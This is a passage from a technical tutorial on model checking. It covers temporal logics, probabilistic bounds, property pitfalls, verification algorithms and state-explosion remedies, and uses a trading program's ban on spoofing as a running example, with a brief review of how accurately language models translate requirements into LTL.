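A CTL formula equivalent to FG idle would have some number n of nested operators. It would have to be true when the budget is n and false when it is unlimited, which is impossible.

Most engineers choose between LTL and CTL, although a larger logic called CTL* contains both. LTL suits requirements on what must happen in every run, and it lets the engineer write a fairness assumption into the formula. CTL suits requirements that an action remain possible, such as resetting the system or shutting it down. Many requirements, including the ban on spoofing, can be written in either logic. Neither can in general compare one run with another, which some definitions of intent require.

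Refinement is another reason to prefer LTL when it can express the property, because an implementation that only removes behaviour from a design still satisfies every LTL formula that the design satisfies. AG EF idle can fail after such a change, as the example with deleted steps showed, so the engineer has to check it again on the finished program. However, CTL is faster to check. Könighofer gives a running time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula for CTL, whereas the time for LTL grows exponentially with the length of the formula, although this difference matters less when formulas are short.

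### Bounds on probability

PCTL, the probabilistic version of CTL, replaces A and E with a probability bound. In a Markov chain, the formula P≥0.9(φ) holds in a state if the paths from that state satisfy φ with probability at least 0.9. In an MDP, the bound has to hold under every policy. PCTL also allows deadlines. For example, F≤5 φ means that φ holds within five steps.

In the MDP for the order program, a resting order has a 0.3 chance of being filled at each step if the program waits, and a 0.1 chance if it tries to withdraw. The formula ¬cancelled U filled means that another trader accepts the order before the program withdraws it. In s1, P≥0.1(¬cancelled U filled) holds, but P≥0.2(¬cancelled U filled) fails because the program may withdraw at once. For a deadline of five steps, the worst policy is to keep waiting, which fills the order in time with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.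 So P≥0.8(F≤5(filled ∨ cancelled)) holds in s1, but the same formula with a bound of 0.9 fails.

Without a deadline, P≥1(F(filled ∨ cancelled)) holds in s1 under every policy, although AF(filled ∨ cancelled) fails there. The run in which the order rests for ever still exists, but has probability 0. The probabilities thus replace the fairness assumption, and they are equally open to doubt. If trading halted and the chance of a fill dropped to 0, a program that always waits would leave its order resting for ever.

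The property P≤0.01(F cancel_planned) bounds the program's own choices. It fails in s0 because one available policy is to place an order intending to cancel it immediately. The failure shows only that the MDP allows this policy. To check a particular program, the engineer first fixes its policy and then checks the resulting Markov chain.

### How a property can be wrong

A formula can be true only because the situation it covers never arises, which engineers call vacuity. Suppose the idle program can wait, and a typo changes the guard on its placing edges from held < 2 to held > 2. The variable held never exceeds 2, so the program never places an order. G(order → F(filled ∨ cancelled)) now holds, and so does the ban on spoofing, but neither result is evidence of how the real program handles orders.

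A simple test for vacuity is to replace the part after the arrow with "false" and run the checker again. The new formula, G(order → false), means that no order ever rests. If it holds, the original held vacuously. In the five-state model it fails, as it should, with the counterexample s0 s1.

Fairness assumptions can cause the same problem. Suppose an engineer assumes GF cancelled, and a colleague later deletes the steps that lead to s4. No run meets the assumption any more, so (GF cancelled) → φ holds for every φ. Checking (GF cancelled) → false exposes the mistake, because this formula holds only when no run meets the assumption.

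A formula can also be too weak. F sets no deadline, so an order that rests for ten years and is then filled or cancelled satisfies the requirement. The formula would be too weak in another way for a program with two orders on the exchange at once. The label order doesn't record which order is resting, so repeated fills of one order could satisfy G(order → F(filled ∨ cancelled)) while the other rests forever. The engineer would need separate labels for the two orders.

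A precise formula can still fail to express what the engineer meant, often because of the English word "until". "The order rests until another trader accepts it" may leave open whether anyone ever accepts it, but the formula order U filled requires that the order eventually be filled.

The ban on spoofing has a subtler fault of this kind. G ¬(order ∧ cancel_planned) forbids every moment at which a resting order has a planned cancellation, which matches the statute only while the program can enter s2 from s0 alone. Suppose the engineer removes s0→s2 and adds s1→s2, for a program that places every order in earnest and sometimes changes its mind. The formula now fails with the counterexample s0 s1 s2, which is lawful. A better formula is

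G(¬order → X ¬(order ∧ cancel_planned)),

which forbids the plan only at the moment when an order first appears. It holds in the changed model, and in the original model it still fails with s0 s2.

### Properties written by language models

Writing such formulas takes training, so researchers have asked whether language models can translate requirements from English. A tool accepts a translation that is syntactically correct, even if the translation is semantically incorrect and does not express the requirement.

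The gap between valid syntax and correct meaning can be very large. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on verifying agents built on language models, cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o's output was syntactically valid 96.1% of the time but semantically correct only 24.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model, meaning one with extra training for the task, reached 34.2%. These results are older and concern PDDL, a language for describing planning problems through objects, a starting situation and a goal, so they don't measure how well current models write LTL.

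Newer results on LTL are better. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 random formulas and described each in four English sentences. They counted a translation as correct only if a tool confirmed that it held on exactly the same traces as the original formula. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 was correct 69.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 66.8%. The weakest of the five models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 46.7%.

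Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. Random formulas can be stranger than any an engineer would write, with up to nine levels of nested temporal operators, so these scores may understate performance on ordinary requirements. Some of the English paraphrases were also faulty, so the researchers reviewed the sentences that every model had failed on and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases. This raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

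These tests used placeholders such as "prop_1" for the atomic propositions. In practice, the translator also has to connect words to labels in a particular model. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports that accuracy drops severely when this step is included. Bayat and colleagues found something similar on instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, where Claude Opus 4.7 was correct only 48.4% of the time.

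In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six language models on 15 requirements from real software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct translations ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The sample is small, and the results varied far more between requirements than between models. All six models were right every time on two requirements, but they averaged 17% on another.

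That requirement allowed a manual override of an automatic mode except under two special conditions. A typical answer, from GPT 5-mini, was

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where a means that the automatic mode is active, e and h are the special conditions, and p means that the override is permitted. When e or h is true, the part before the arrow is false and the whole implication is true. A system that permits the override under exactly the forbidden conditions would therefore satisfy the formula.

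Newcomb and Ochoa recorded only two syntax errors. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true even though the system violated the requirement. Both kinds of error can produce a false "yes". Some models also used separate propositions for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful". Both propositions could then be true at once in a model unless the engineer rules that out.

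Newcomb and Ochoa expect scores for particular models to go out of date quickly, but the need to check the translation will probably last longer. Bayat and colleagues have a program turn each formula back into English by fixed rules, so the user can confirm it before anything depends on it. This helps less with deeply nested formulas, whose literal English is hard to follow. Users can also ask for two independent translations and have a tool compare them. If they differ, the tool can return a trace that satisfies one and violates the other, and someone who knows the requirement can judge that trace without reading either formula. Two translations that agree may still share the same mistake.

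## How the check is computed

The algorithm depends on the kind of property. For an invariant, the checker only has to search the reachable states. For a CTL formula, it computes the set of states where each part of the formula holds. For an LTL formula, it looks for a loop that violates the formula. For a probability bound, it solves equations.

### Searching for a bad state

The ban on spoofing is an invariant, with the condition ¬(order ∧ cancel_planned). To check it, the checker records every state it has found and keeps a stack, which holds the path from the initial state to the state it is currently examining. On the order program, the search might go as follows:

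1. The checker starts at s0, which satisfies the condition.
2. It moves to s1, which also satisfies the condition.
3. From s1 it moves to s3. The only step from s3 leads back to s0, so the checker takes s3 off the stack and returns to s1. It then does the same with s4.
4. Nothing new is left at s1, so the checker returns to s0 and takes the remaining step, to s2. The label of s2 violates the condition.

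The stack now contains s0 and s2, and this path is the counterexample. If the checker had tried s2 before s1, it would have found the same counterexample immediately. If the programmer removes the step s0→s2, the search ends after visiting s0, s1, s3 and s4, and the checker reports that the invariant holds.

This is a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before trying another. A breadth-first search examines all states one step from the start, then all states two steps away, and so on. It therefore always returns a shortest counterexample. If the model has the step s1→s2 as well as s0→s2, a depth-first search might return s0 s1 s2, but a breadth-first search returns s0 s2. TLC, the checker for TLA+, searches breadth-first by default.

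The checker can also search backwards from the states that violate the condition. In the order program, it starts from s2 and finds s0, which is an initial state, so the invariant fails. Without the step s0→s2, only s2 itself leads to s2, so the search ends after one state. A backward search can take longer than this, because it may explore states that the program can never reach.

Some safety properties depend on the past, such as "a fill comes only if an order was resting a moment earlier". The checker can turn this property into an invariant by adding a bit that records whether order was true in the previous state. It then searches over pairs of a state and a bit value. Seven of the ten pairs are reachable. The property holds because (s3, no), a fill with no order in the previous state, is not one of them.

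The same bit is enough to check the more careful ban on spoofing, G(¬order → X ¬(order ∧ cancel_planned)). The bad pair is (s2, no), which the original program reaches in one step. If the program can enter s2 only from s1, it reaches (s2, yes) but never (s2, no), so the formula holds. Baier and Katoen use this method for every safety property whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise.

### Labelling states with CTL formulas

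A CTL formula is true or false at each state, so the checker can start with the formula's smallest parts and work outwards. For AG EF idle, it first finds the states where idle holds, then those where EF idle holds, and finally those where the whole formula holds. Könighofer describes this as adding each part of the formula to the labels of the states that satisfy it.

To compute EF idle, the checker begins with the states where idle holds and repeatedly adds every state that has a step into the set:

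- T₀ = {s0}
- T₁ = {s0, s3, s4}
- T₂ = {s0, s1, s2, s3, s4}

The set Tᵢ contains the states that can reach idle in at most i steps. T₂ contains every state, so EF idle holds in all of them, and therefore AG EF idle does too.

The final set is a fixed point, meaning that another round of the calculation leaves it unchanged. It solves the equation

T = {states where idle holds} ∪ {states with a next state in T}.

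This equation can have several solutions, and EF idle is the smallest. For example, suppose the programmer deletes the four steps from s1 and s2 to s3 and s4. The calculation then stops at {s0, s3, s4}, which is correct because a resting order can no longer end. The set of all five states also solves the equation, because s1 and s2 each have a step to themselves. This larger solution is wrong, because s1 and s2 now lead only to themselves and never reach idle.

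For AF(filled ∨ cancelled), the checker computes a largest solution instead. It rewrites the formula as ¬EG ¬(filled ∨ cancelled) and looks for states from which the program can avoid both endings for ever. It starts with all the states where neither ending holds, {s0, s1, s2}, and removes any state that has no next state in the set. It removes none, because s0 leads to s1, and s1 and s2 lead to themselves. So EG ¬(filled ∨ cancelled) holds in s0, s1 and s2. AF(filled ∨ cancelled) therefore holds only in s3 and s4, so AG(order → AF(filled ∨ cancelled)) fails.

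If an order could rest for only one step, s1 and s2 would have no steps back to themselves. The checker would remove both in the first round because they would then lead only to s3 and s4. It would next remove s0, which leads only to s1 and s2. The set would then be empty, so AF(filled ∨ cancelled) would hold in every state.

Baier and Katoen make the removal efficient by giving each state a counter that starts at the number of its next states. Whenever the checker rules out a state, it subtracts 1 from the counter of every state that leads there, and it removes any state whose counter reaches 0. In the original program, the counter of s1 starts at 3 and falls to 1 when the checker rules out s3 and s4. It never reaches 0 because s1 also leads to itself.

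Könighofer computes EG differently, using strongly connected components, which are sets of states that can all reach one another. The checker deletes the states that violate the condition, finds the components that contain at least one step, and searches backwards from them. In the order program, {s1} and {s2} are two such components, and s0 leads to both, so the answer is the same.

One worked example is a seven-state model of an oven. The requirement is that the oven never reaches a state where "start" is on and it could stay cold for ever. The oven is cold in five states, but from one of them it must warm up, so EG ¬heat ("the oven can stay cold for ever") holds in only four. "Start" is on in two of those four, and all seven states can reach at least one of the two, so the requirement fails in every state.

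### Finding a loop that violates an LTL formula

The labelling method doesn't work directly for LTL because an LTL formula is true or false of a trace, and many traces can start from the same state. Instead, the checker negates the formula and searches the model for a trace that satisfies the negation. Any such trace is a counterexample, and if there is none, the original formula holds.

For G(order → F(filled ∨ cancelled)), the negation is

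F(order ∧ G ¬(filled ∨ cancelled)),

which means that at some point an order is resting and from then on nothing is filled or cancelled. The checker translates the negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads infinite traces one label at a time. The automaton accepts a trace if it has a run on that trace that visits an accepting state infinitely often. This one needs two states, q0 and q1, where q0 is the initial state and q1 is accepting:

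- In q0, the automaton can read any label and stay in q0.
- In q0, if the label contains order but neither filled nor cancelled, the automaton can also move to q1.
- In q1, it can read only labels without filled or cancelled, and it stays in q1.

The automaton is nondeterministic because it can stay in q0 or move to q1 when an order is resting. If it moves to q1 and the order later ends, that run stops and is not accepting. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one choice of when to move gives an accepting run.

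Next, the checker combines the model and the automaton into a product. Each state of the product is a pair, consisting of a state of the model and the automaton's state after reading its label. Seven pairs are reachable:

| Pair | Next pairs |
|---|---|
| (s0, q0) | (s1, q0), (s1, q1), (s2, q0), (s2, q1) |
| (s1, q0) | (s1, q0), (s1, q1), (s3, q0), (s4, q0) |
| (s1, q1) | (s1, q1) |
| (s2, q0) | (s2, q0), (s2, q1), (s3, q0), (s4, q0) |
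| (s2, q1) | (s2, q1) |
| (s3, q0) | (s0, q0) |
| (s4, q0) | (s0, q0) |

A counterexample exists exactly when the product has a reachable cycle through an accepting pair, because there are finitely many pairs and a run that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must visit at least one of them infinitely often. Here the accepting pair (s1, q1) has a step to itself, so the path (s0, q0) (s1, q1) (s1, q1) … gives the counterexample s0 s1 s1 s1 …, in which the order rests for ever.

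### Nested depth-first search

The simplest way to look for such a cycle is to find all the accepting pairs and start a new search from each one to see whether it leads back to itself. This is slow on large models because the searches may cover the same ground many times. Baier and Katoen give a faster method, nested depth-first search, which uses two searches:

1. The outer search explores the product depth-first.
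2. When the outer search has finished with everything reachable from an accepting pair, it pauses, and an inner search looks for a path from that pair back to itself.
3. The inner search marks every pair it visits, and later inner searches skip the marked pairs.

Each search visits a pair at most once, so the total time is proportional to the size of the product. When the inner search finds a cycle, the outer stack contains the path to the cycle and the inner stack contains the cycle. Together they form the lasso that the checker returns.

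The timing in the second step is essential. Suppose a graph has the steps a→b, b→c, c→d and d→c, and b and d are accepting. The only cycle is between c and d. If an inner search started as soon as the outer search reached b, it would mark c and d without finding a way back to b. A later inner search from d would skip c because it was already marked, and so miss the cycle. The outer search finishes with d before b, so with the correct timing the inner search from d runs first and finds the cycle.

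The checker can also build the product during the search. In the order program, if the outer search tries (s1, q1) first, the checker finds the counterexample after building two of the seven pairs. To confirm that a formula holds, though, it has to visit every reachable pair.

Putting a fairness assumption in front of an LTL formula lengthens the formula, which can make the automaton exponentially larger. Baier and Katoen suggest leaving the automaton unchanged and adapting the search for cycles instead. In the product above, the only accepting cycles are the loops at (s1, q1) and (s2, q1). Both violate weak fairness for cancelling, so the adapted search ignores them and reports that the requirement holds.

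### Turning a formula into an automaton

It is easy to find the two-state automaton above by hand, but a checker needs a method for every LTL formula. In Baier and Katoen's construction, each state of the automaton lists which parts of the formula are true at the current position. For order U filled, the parts are order, filled and the whole formula. The rule connecting them is that order U filled is true now if

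- filled is true now, or
- order is true now and order U filled is true at the next position.

Five of the eight combinations of true and false are consistent with this rule, and these are the automaton's states. The rule also determines which states can follow which.

The rule alone would accept some traces that violate the property. On the trace {order} {order} {order} …, a run could mark order U filled as true at every position because it is also marked true at the next, even though filled is never true. To exclude this run, the construction makes a state accepting only if filled is true or order U filled is false. The run never visits such a state, so the automaton rejects it.

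A formula with k parts can have up to 2ᵏ combinations. Tools use better constructions that often give much smaller automata (two states are enough for order U filled), but exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. Baier and Katoen prove this with formulas requiring that the first n labels of a trace are repeated in the next n positions. To check the repetition, an automaton needs a different state for each possible sequence of n labels, so it has at least 2ⁿ states. For n = 20, that is more than a million states, although the length of the formula grows only polynomially with n.

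### Probabilities in a Markov chain

To check a probability bound on a Markov chain, the checker writes one equation for each state. Take the MDP for the order program and fix a policy that places 80% of its orders in earnest and 20% in order to cancel them. It always waits in s1 and withdraws at once in s2. Let xᵢ be the probability, starting from sᵢ, that another trader accepts the order before the program withdraws it. Then x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0, and

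- x₀ = 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂
- x₁ = 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₃
- x₂ = 0.1x₃ + 0.9x₄

The second equation gives x₁ = 1 and the third gives x₂ = 0.1, so x₀ = 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82. Under this policy, the formula P≥0.8(¬cancelled U filled) therefore holds from s0, but the same formula with a bound of 0.9 fails.

The equations don't always have a unique solution. If trading halts while the program waits, the order stays in s1 with probability 1, and the second equation becomes x₁ = x₁, which every number satisfies. The correct value is 0, since no fill can happen. To avoid this, the checker first searches backwards from the target and sets the probability to 0 for every state that has no path to it.

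A graph search can also find the states from which the probability of reaching the target is 1. Baier and Katoen prove that a finite Markov chain reaches its target with probability 1 exactly when every state it can enter before the target still has a path to the target. So a program that always waits would still get a fill with probability 1 if the chance of a fill at each step were one in a million instead of 0.3.

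The result depends on the chain being finite. Suppose a counter goes up by 1 with probability p and down by 1 otherwise. From any positive number, it eventually reaches 0 with probability 1 if p is at most 1/2, but with probability less than 1 if p is greater than 1/2. The graph is the same in both cases, so a graph search alone can't determine whether the probability is 1.

### Maximum and minimum probabilities in an MDP

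A probability bound on an MDP has to hold under every policy, so the checker computes the lowest probability over all policies for a bound such as P≥0.1, and the highest for a bound such as P≤0.1. There are usually too many policies to try one by one. A model with 100 states and two actions in each state has 2¹⁰⁰ policies, even counting only those that always choose the same action in a given state.

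Three states are enough to show how the calculation works. An order is resting in s1, and s3 and s4 are the two endings. Let x be the probability of a fill from s1. Waiting gives 0.7x + 0.3, and withdrawing gives 0.1, so

- the maximum satisfies x = max(0.7x + 0.3, 0.1)
- the minimum satisfies x = min(0.7x + 0.3, 0.1)

Value iteration solves these equations by starting with x = 0 and repeatedly putting the latest value into the right-hand side:

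| Round | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.1 |

The maximum probability approaches 1, the value given earlier for always waiting, and the minimum is 0.1, the value for withdrawing at once. When a bound such as P≥0.2(¬cancelled U filled) fails in s1, the counterexample is a policy (here, "withdraw at once") rather than a single path. For a deadline of five steps, the checker stops after five rounds.

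Linear programming gives the exact answer without repeated rounds. A linear program asks for the largest or smallest value of a sum, subject to inequalities. The minimum probability is the largest x that satisfies both

x ≤ 0.7x + 0.3 and x ≤ 0.1.

The first inequality means x ≤ 1, so the answer is 0.1. For the maximum, the checker reverses both inequalities and finds the smallest x, which is 1. With more states, each action in each state has its own inequality, and the checker maximises or minimises the sum of all the unknowns.

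Value iteration can stop too early. Suppose that, at each step of waiting, another trader accepts the order with probability 0.001, the exchange cancels it with probability 0.001, and otherwise it stays. Withdrawing still gives a fill with probability 0.1. If the program always waits, a fill and a cancellation are equally likely, so the true maximum probability of a fill is 0.5. But value iteration gives 0.1 after the first round and 0.1008 after the second. A checker that stops when the value changes by less than 0.001 would return 0.1008 and wrongly confirm that the probability of a fill is at most 0.2.

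One remedy is to run a second calculation that starts at 1 and comes down. After two rounds it is at about 0.998, and the large gap between the two values shows that neither is reliable yet. The checker continues until the gap is small enough. PRISM and Storm, the main tools for this kind of model, both offer methods that limit the error this way. If the true probability lies exactly on the bound in the formula, a tiny rounding error can change the answer, so the checker needs exact arithmetic.

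Some requirements, such as GF filled, concern what happens infinitely often. Baier and Katoen check these using end components. An end component is a set of states, with some of the actions available in them. Using only those actions, the agent can stay in the set for ever and get from any state in it to any other. Under every policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. In the MDP for the order program, every end component contains s3, because a fill is possible whether the program waits or withdraws. So GF filled has probability 1 under every policy.

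That result depends on the 0.1 chance of a fill during a withdrawal. If this chance were 0, the states s0, s1 and s4 would form an end component without s3. A program that withdraws every order immediately would stay in those states forever, and GF filled would have probability 0.

### How long the algorithms take

The table gives worst-case running times, ignoring constant factors. Here n is the number of states, m is the number of steps between them, and |φ| is the length of the formula.

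| Property | Method | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Graph search | n(1 + \|φ\|) + m |
| CTL formula | Labelling | (n + m) × \|φ\| |
| LTL formula | Automaton and search for a cycle | (n + m) × 2 to the power \|φ\| |
| PCTL formula on an MDP | Linear programming | polynomial in the size of the MDP × \|φ\| × the longest deadline |

LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time.

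Baier and Katoen first prove a weaker result that makes it easier to see why checking LTL is hard. A Hamiltonian path visits every point of a graph exactly once, and deciding whether a graph has one is famously hard. They turn the graph into a transition system and write a short LTL formula that means "this path does not visit every point exactly once". The formula fails exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian path, so a fast algorithm for checking LTL would also solve the Hamiltonian path problem quickly.

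CTL's advantage in the table holds when a requirement's CTL and LTL formulas have similar lengths, as they do for the requirements on the order program. Baier and Katoen warn against concluding that CTL model checking is more efficient in general, because some requirements have a short LTL formula while every equivalent CTL formula is extremely long (assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe). For example, their CTL formula for Hamiltonian paths lists every possible order of the points, which means 3,628,800 orders for ten points.

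For most practical requirements, the size of the model matters more than the length of the formula. The LTL requirement on the order program needs an automaton with only two states, so the product has at most twice as many states as the model. But the model's size, n, can grow exponentially with the number of components and variables.

For MDPs, the polynomial bound applies to linear programming. Value iteration can need a very large number of rounds, as the example with the 0.001 probabilities suggests, but each round takes little computation. Value iteration is often more practical on large models.

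### The main tools

Model checkers and their input languages usually suit particular kinds of systems, as Merz notes. SPIN is designed for concurrent processes that exchange messages or share variables. The engineer describes the processes in the Promela language and writes the requirements in LTL. SPIN builds the product as it searches, using nested depth-first search to find cycles.

SPIN's weak fairness option applies to whole processes. If the order program is a single process, it doesn't exclude the run s0 s1 s1 …, because the process takes a step each time it waits. The engineer still has to write the assumption about cancelling.

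NuSMV checks both CTL and LTL, and engineers often use it for hardware. Its predecessor, SMV, had an early success with the Futurebus+ standard's cache protocol, which keeps copies of the same data consistent across a computer's memories. In the lecture slides *Model Checking*, Kretinsky (2020) reports that SMV found several bugs after people had spent four years trying to validate the protocol by other means. The newer nuXmv extends NuSMV to some models with infinitely many states, such as programs whose variables can be any integer or real number. Both tools can work with whole sets of states instead of listing states one by one.

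PRISM and Storm check properties written in PCTL and related logics on Markov chains and MDPs. Storm can read models written in PRISM's language, so an engineer can run the same model in both tools and compare the answers, which is a useful precaution when the result depends on numerical approximation.

SPIN, NuSMV, PRISM and Storm are open source, while nuXmv is free only for academic and other non-commercial use. None of the five covers every property in the order program's specification. An engineer could check AG EF idle with NuSMV and the probability of a fill with PRISM, but would then have to keep two models consistent.

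## Checking models too large to search state by state

Suppose a firm runs ten independent copies of the order program. A state of the combined model records the current state of all ten copies, so the model has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 states. With twenty copies, it has 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. Computer scientists call this exponential growth "state explosion". A checker that examines a million states per second would take about ten seconds to check the ten-copy model and about three years to check the twenty-copy model. Storing the larger model's states at eight bytes each would take about 760 terabytes.

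Clarke, Biere and colleagues (2001) recall in *Bounded Model Checking Using Satisfiability Solving* that the first model checkers could generally handle fewer than a million states. A circuit with about twenty latches, components that each store one bit, has roughly that many. Later methods can handle far more states, but none is fast on every model.

### Simplifying the model first

The remedy that takes the least work is to let a tool remove irrelevant variables the engineer left in the model. The tool starts from the variables in the formula, adds every variable that affects them, and continues until it finds no more. It then deletes the rest of the model. Clarke and colleagues call this the cone of influence reduction. If the ten copies are independent, the ban on spoofing for one copy depends on that copy alone. Checking them separately takes ten searches of five states each.

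Identical components also allow a smaller search. If it doesn't matter which copy is in which state, the checker can record only how many copies are in each of the five states. That leaves 1,001 combinations for ten copies and 10,626 for twenty.

Neither shortcut works if the components both interact and differ. Suppose twenty copies trade different products through one account, which allows at most three resting orders at once. Whether a copy can place an order depends on all the others, and the copies are no longer interchangeable. The limit rules out some combinations, but about 1.5 × 10¹² states remain.

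### Binary decision diagrams

Instead of listing the states in a set, a checker can store a formula that is true in exactly those states. A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a compact way to store such a formula. Take two copies of the order program. Let a mean that the first copy has an order resting and b that it plans to cancel, and let c and d mean the same for the second copy. The formula (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) is true when at least one copy violates the ban on spoofing. Its diagram has four nodes:

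```
a ---1---> b ---1---> TRUE
|          |
0          0
|          |
v          |
c <--------+
|
+----1---> d ---1---> TRUE
|          |
0          0
|          |
v          |
FALSE <----+
```

To evaluate the formula, we start at a and, at each node, follow the line marked 1 if the variable is true and 0 if it is false. When only b is false, the route is a, b, c, d, TRUE. A truth table would need 16 rows. The diagram is smaller because only c and d matter once the first copy is known not to be spoofing, so both routes lead to the same node.

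The order of the variables can greatly affect the size of the diagram. With n copies, the diagram needs 2n nodes if each copy's two variables are next to each other, but 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 if all the "resting" variables come before all the "plans to cancel" variables. For twenty copies, the first order needs 40 nodes and the second needs 2,097,150. Tools use rules of thumb to choose an order, because the known algorithms for finding a good one take exponential time.

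The checker also stores the model's steps as a diagram, T(s, s′), which is true when the model has a step from s to s′. If R is the set of states found so far, the states one step further on are those that satisfy

∃s (R(s) ∧ T(s, s′)).

The checker adds these states to R and repeats until R stops changing. This is the fixed-point calculation from the previous section, applied to whole sets. For a given variable order, each set has only one diagram, so the checker can easily tell when two sets are equal. In the model of ten independent copies, every state is within 20 steps of the start, so the calculation finds all 9,765,625 states in 20 rounds.

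BDDs work well for the twenty copies with the shared account. If the engineer encodes each copy's state in three bits, the diagram for all 1.5 × 10¹² states needs at most 240 nodes. It stays small because it only has to distinguish whether 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the copies read so far have an order resting.

Burch, Clarke and colleagues presented this approach in *Symbolic model checking* (1990) for models with 10²⁰ states and more. In the 1992 journal version, they tested it on pipelined circuits, which begin one operation before the previous one has finished. One with 12-bit registers had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. The BDD for the circuit's steps grew only in proportion to the number of bits per register, because few signals pass from one bit position to the next. If the circuit could also multiply, the BDD would quickly become unmanageable. BDDs therefore work best on models with a regular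 structure, and it is hard to predict whether a BDD will fit in memory.

### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking looks for a counterexample of at most k steps. The checker writes the question "Can the model reach a bad state within k steps?" as a single formula:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ)).

I is true of initial states, and s₀ to sₖ now stand for the successive states of an unknown run. A satisfiability (SAT) solver, which looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true, then searches for such a run. For the ban on spoofing, k = 1 is enough, and the solver returns the order program's idle state followed by its spoofing state. For a liveness property, the formula describes a lasso by requiring a step from the last state back to an earlier one.

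If the solver finds nothing, the model has no error within k steps, but it may have one later. Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a two-bit counter that starts at 00. It cannot reach 11 in two steps, but it does in three. Or suppose a trading program places 100 honest orders before it first spoofs. Each honest order takes at least three steps, so the first violation comes at step 301 or later, and a check with k = 300 finds no error.

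The result is a proof if every reachable state can be reached within k steps. Two steps are enough for the order program, but a 20-bit counter needs 1,048,575. The formula gets longer with every step, so the method soon becomes impractical for models that need many steps.

Bounded model checking can still find errors in models that BDD-based checkers cannot handle. Clarke and colleagues compared the two methods on a 16-bit multiplier, checking one output bit at a time. One BDD-based checker had not finished the eighth bit after 17 hours, and another exceeded a gigabyte of memory on the ninth. Bounded model checking with the faster of two SAT solvers checked all 16 bits in about 18 minutes and never used more than 5 megabytes.

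They also tested a circuit that gives its users exclusive access to a shared resource. Without a limit on how long a counterexample could be, they could only rule out counterexamples of the lengths they tried. When they broke the model by removing some fairness assumptions, both solvers found a two-step loop almost instantly.

### k-induction and IC3

SAT solvers can also prove that an invariant holds for runs of any length. For example, in the version of the order program that may hold at most two purchases, the engineer might store the variable `held` in two bits. Two bits can also represent 3, so the checker has to prove that `held` never exceeds 2.

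Ordinary induction requires that the condition be true at the start and that no step lead from a state where it is true to one where it is false. The second requirement fails here. In the state ⟨resting, 2⟩, where an order is resting and held is 2, a fill would raise held to 3. The program can never enter this state, because a guard stops it from placing an order when held is 2. However, the induction step covers all states that satisfy the condition, including unreachable ones.

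k-induction strengthens the argument by looking at longer paths:

1. No run violates the condition in its first k states.
2. No path anywhere in the model has k states that satisfy the condition followed by one that violates it.

With k = 2, a violation would need a state before ⟨resting, 2⟩. The guard rules out arriving there by placing an order, but the program can wait, so ⟨resting, 2⟩ can come before itself. Increasing k doesn't help, because the program can wait any number of times. The usual solution is to require all states on the path to be different. This is safe because a shortest path to a violation never repeats a state. The proof now succeeds with k = 2.

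In a finite model, k-induction with this extra requirement eventually proves every true invariant, but the necessary k can be enormous if the model has long paths through unreachable states.

An alternative is to prove a stronger condition. "held is at most 2, and if an order is resting, held is below 2" passes ordinary induction immediately. IC3, an algorithm that Aaron Bradley published in 2011, looks for such conditions automatically. It keeps a list of conditions F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, where Fᵢ is true in every state that the model can reach within i steps, and possibly in others. In outline, it works as follows:

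1. Ask the SAT solver for a state that satisfies the latest condition and leads to a violation in one step. In the example, this is ⟨resting, 2⟩.
2. Ask whether any other state that satisfies the previous condition leads to that state. If so, repeat the question for the new state. A chain that goes all the way back to an initial state is a counterexample.
3. If there is no such state, exclude ⟨resting, 2⟩ from the condition, along with as many similar states as possible. For instance, one exclusion can cover the state both with and without a plan to cancel.
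4. When nothing that satisfies the latest condition leads to a violation, add another condition to the list. If two neighbouring conditions become identical, no step leads out of them, which proves the invariant.

Each solver query covers a single step, so the formulas don't grow with the length of the run as they do in bounded model checking. But some proofs need a huge number of exclusions.

### Partial-order reduction

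When processes run side by side, much of the state explosion comes from interleaving. Suppose two independent copies of the order program are idle and each is about to place an honest order. If the first copy goes first, the system passes through (s1, s0); if the second does, it passes through (s0, s1). Both routes end in (s1, s1), and partial-order reduction explores only one of them. If ten copies each take one step, the steps can occur in 3,628,800 different sequences, which together cover 1,024 combined states. A single sequence passes through only 11 of those states.

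The checker can skip one sequence of two steps only if the steps are independent, meaning that neither prevents the other and the result is the same either way. For example, if a shared account has room for only one more order, two steps that each place an order are not independent, because whichever comes first blocks the other.

The step the checker takes first must also leave every fact in the formula unchanged. For example, the state (s0, s1) violates the requirement "the second copy never has an order resting while the first is idle", but a checker that always moved the first copy first would skip that state.

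Finally, the checker must not postpone a step forever. The first copy can wait repeatedly in s1, and a search that followed only this loop would miss that the second copy can spoof.

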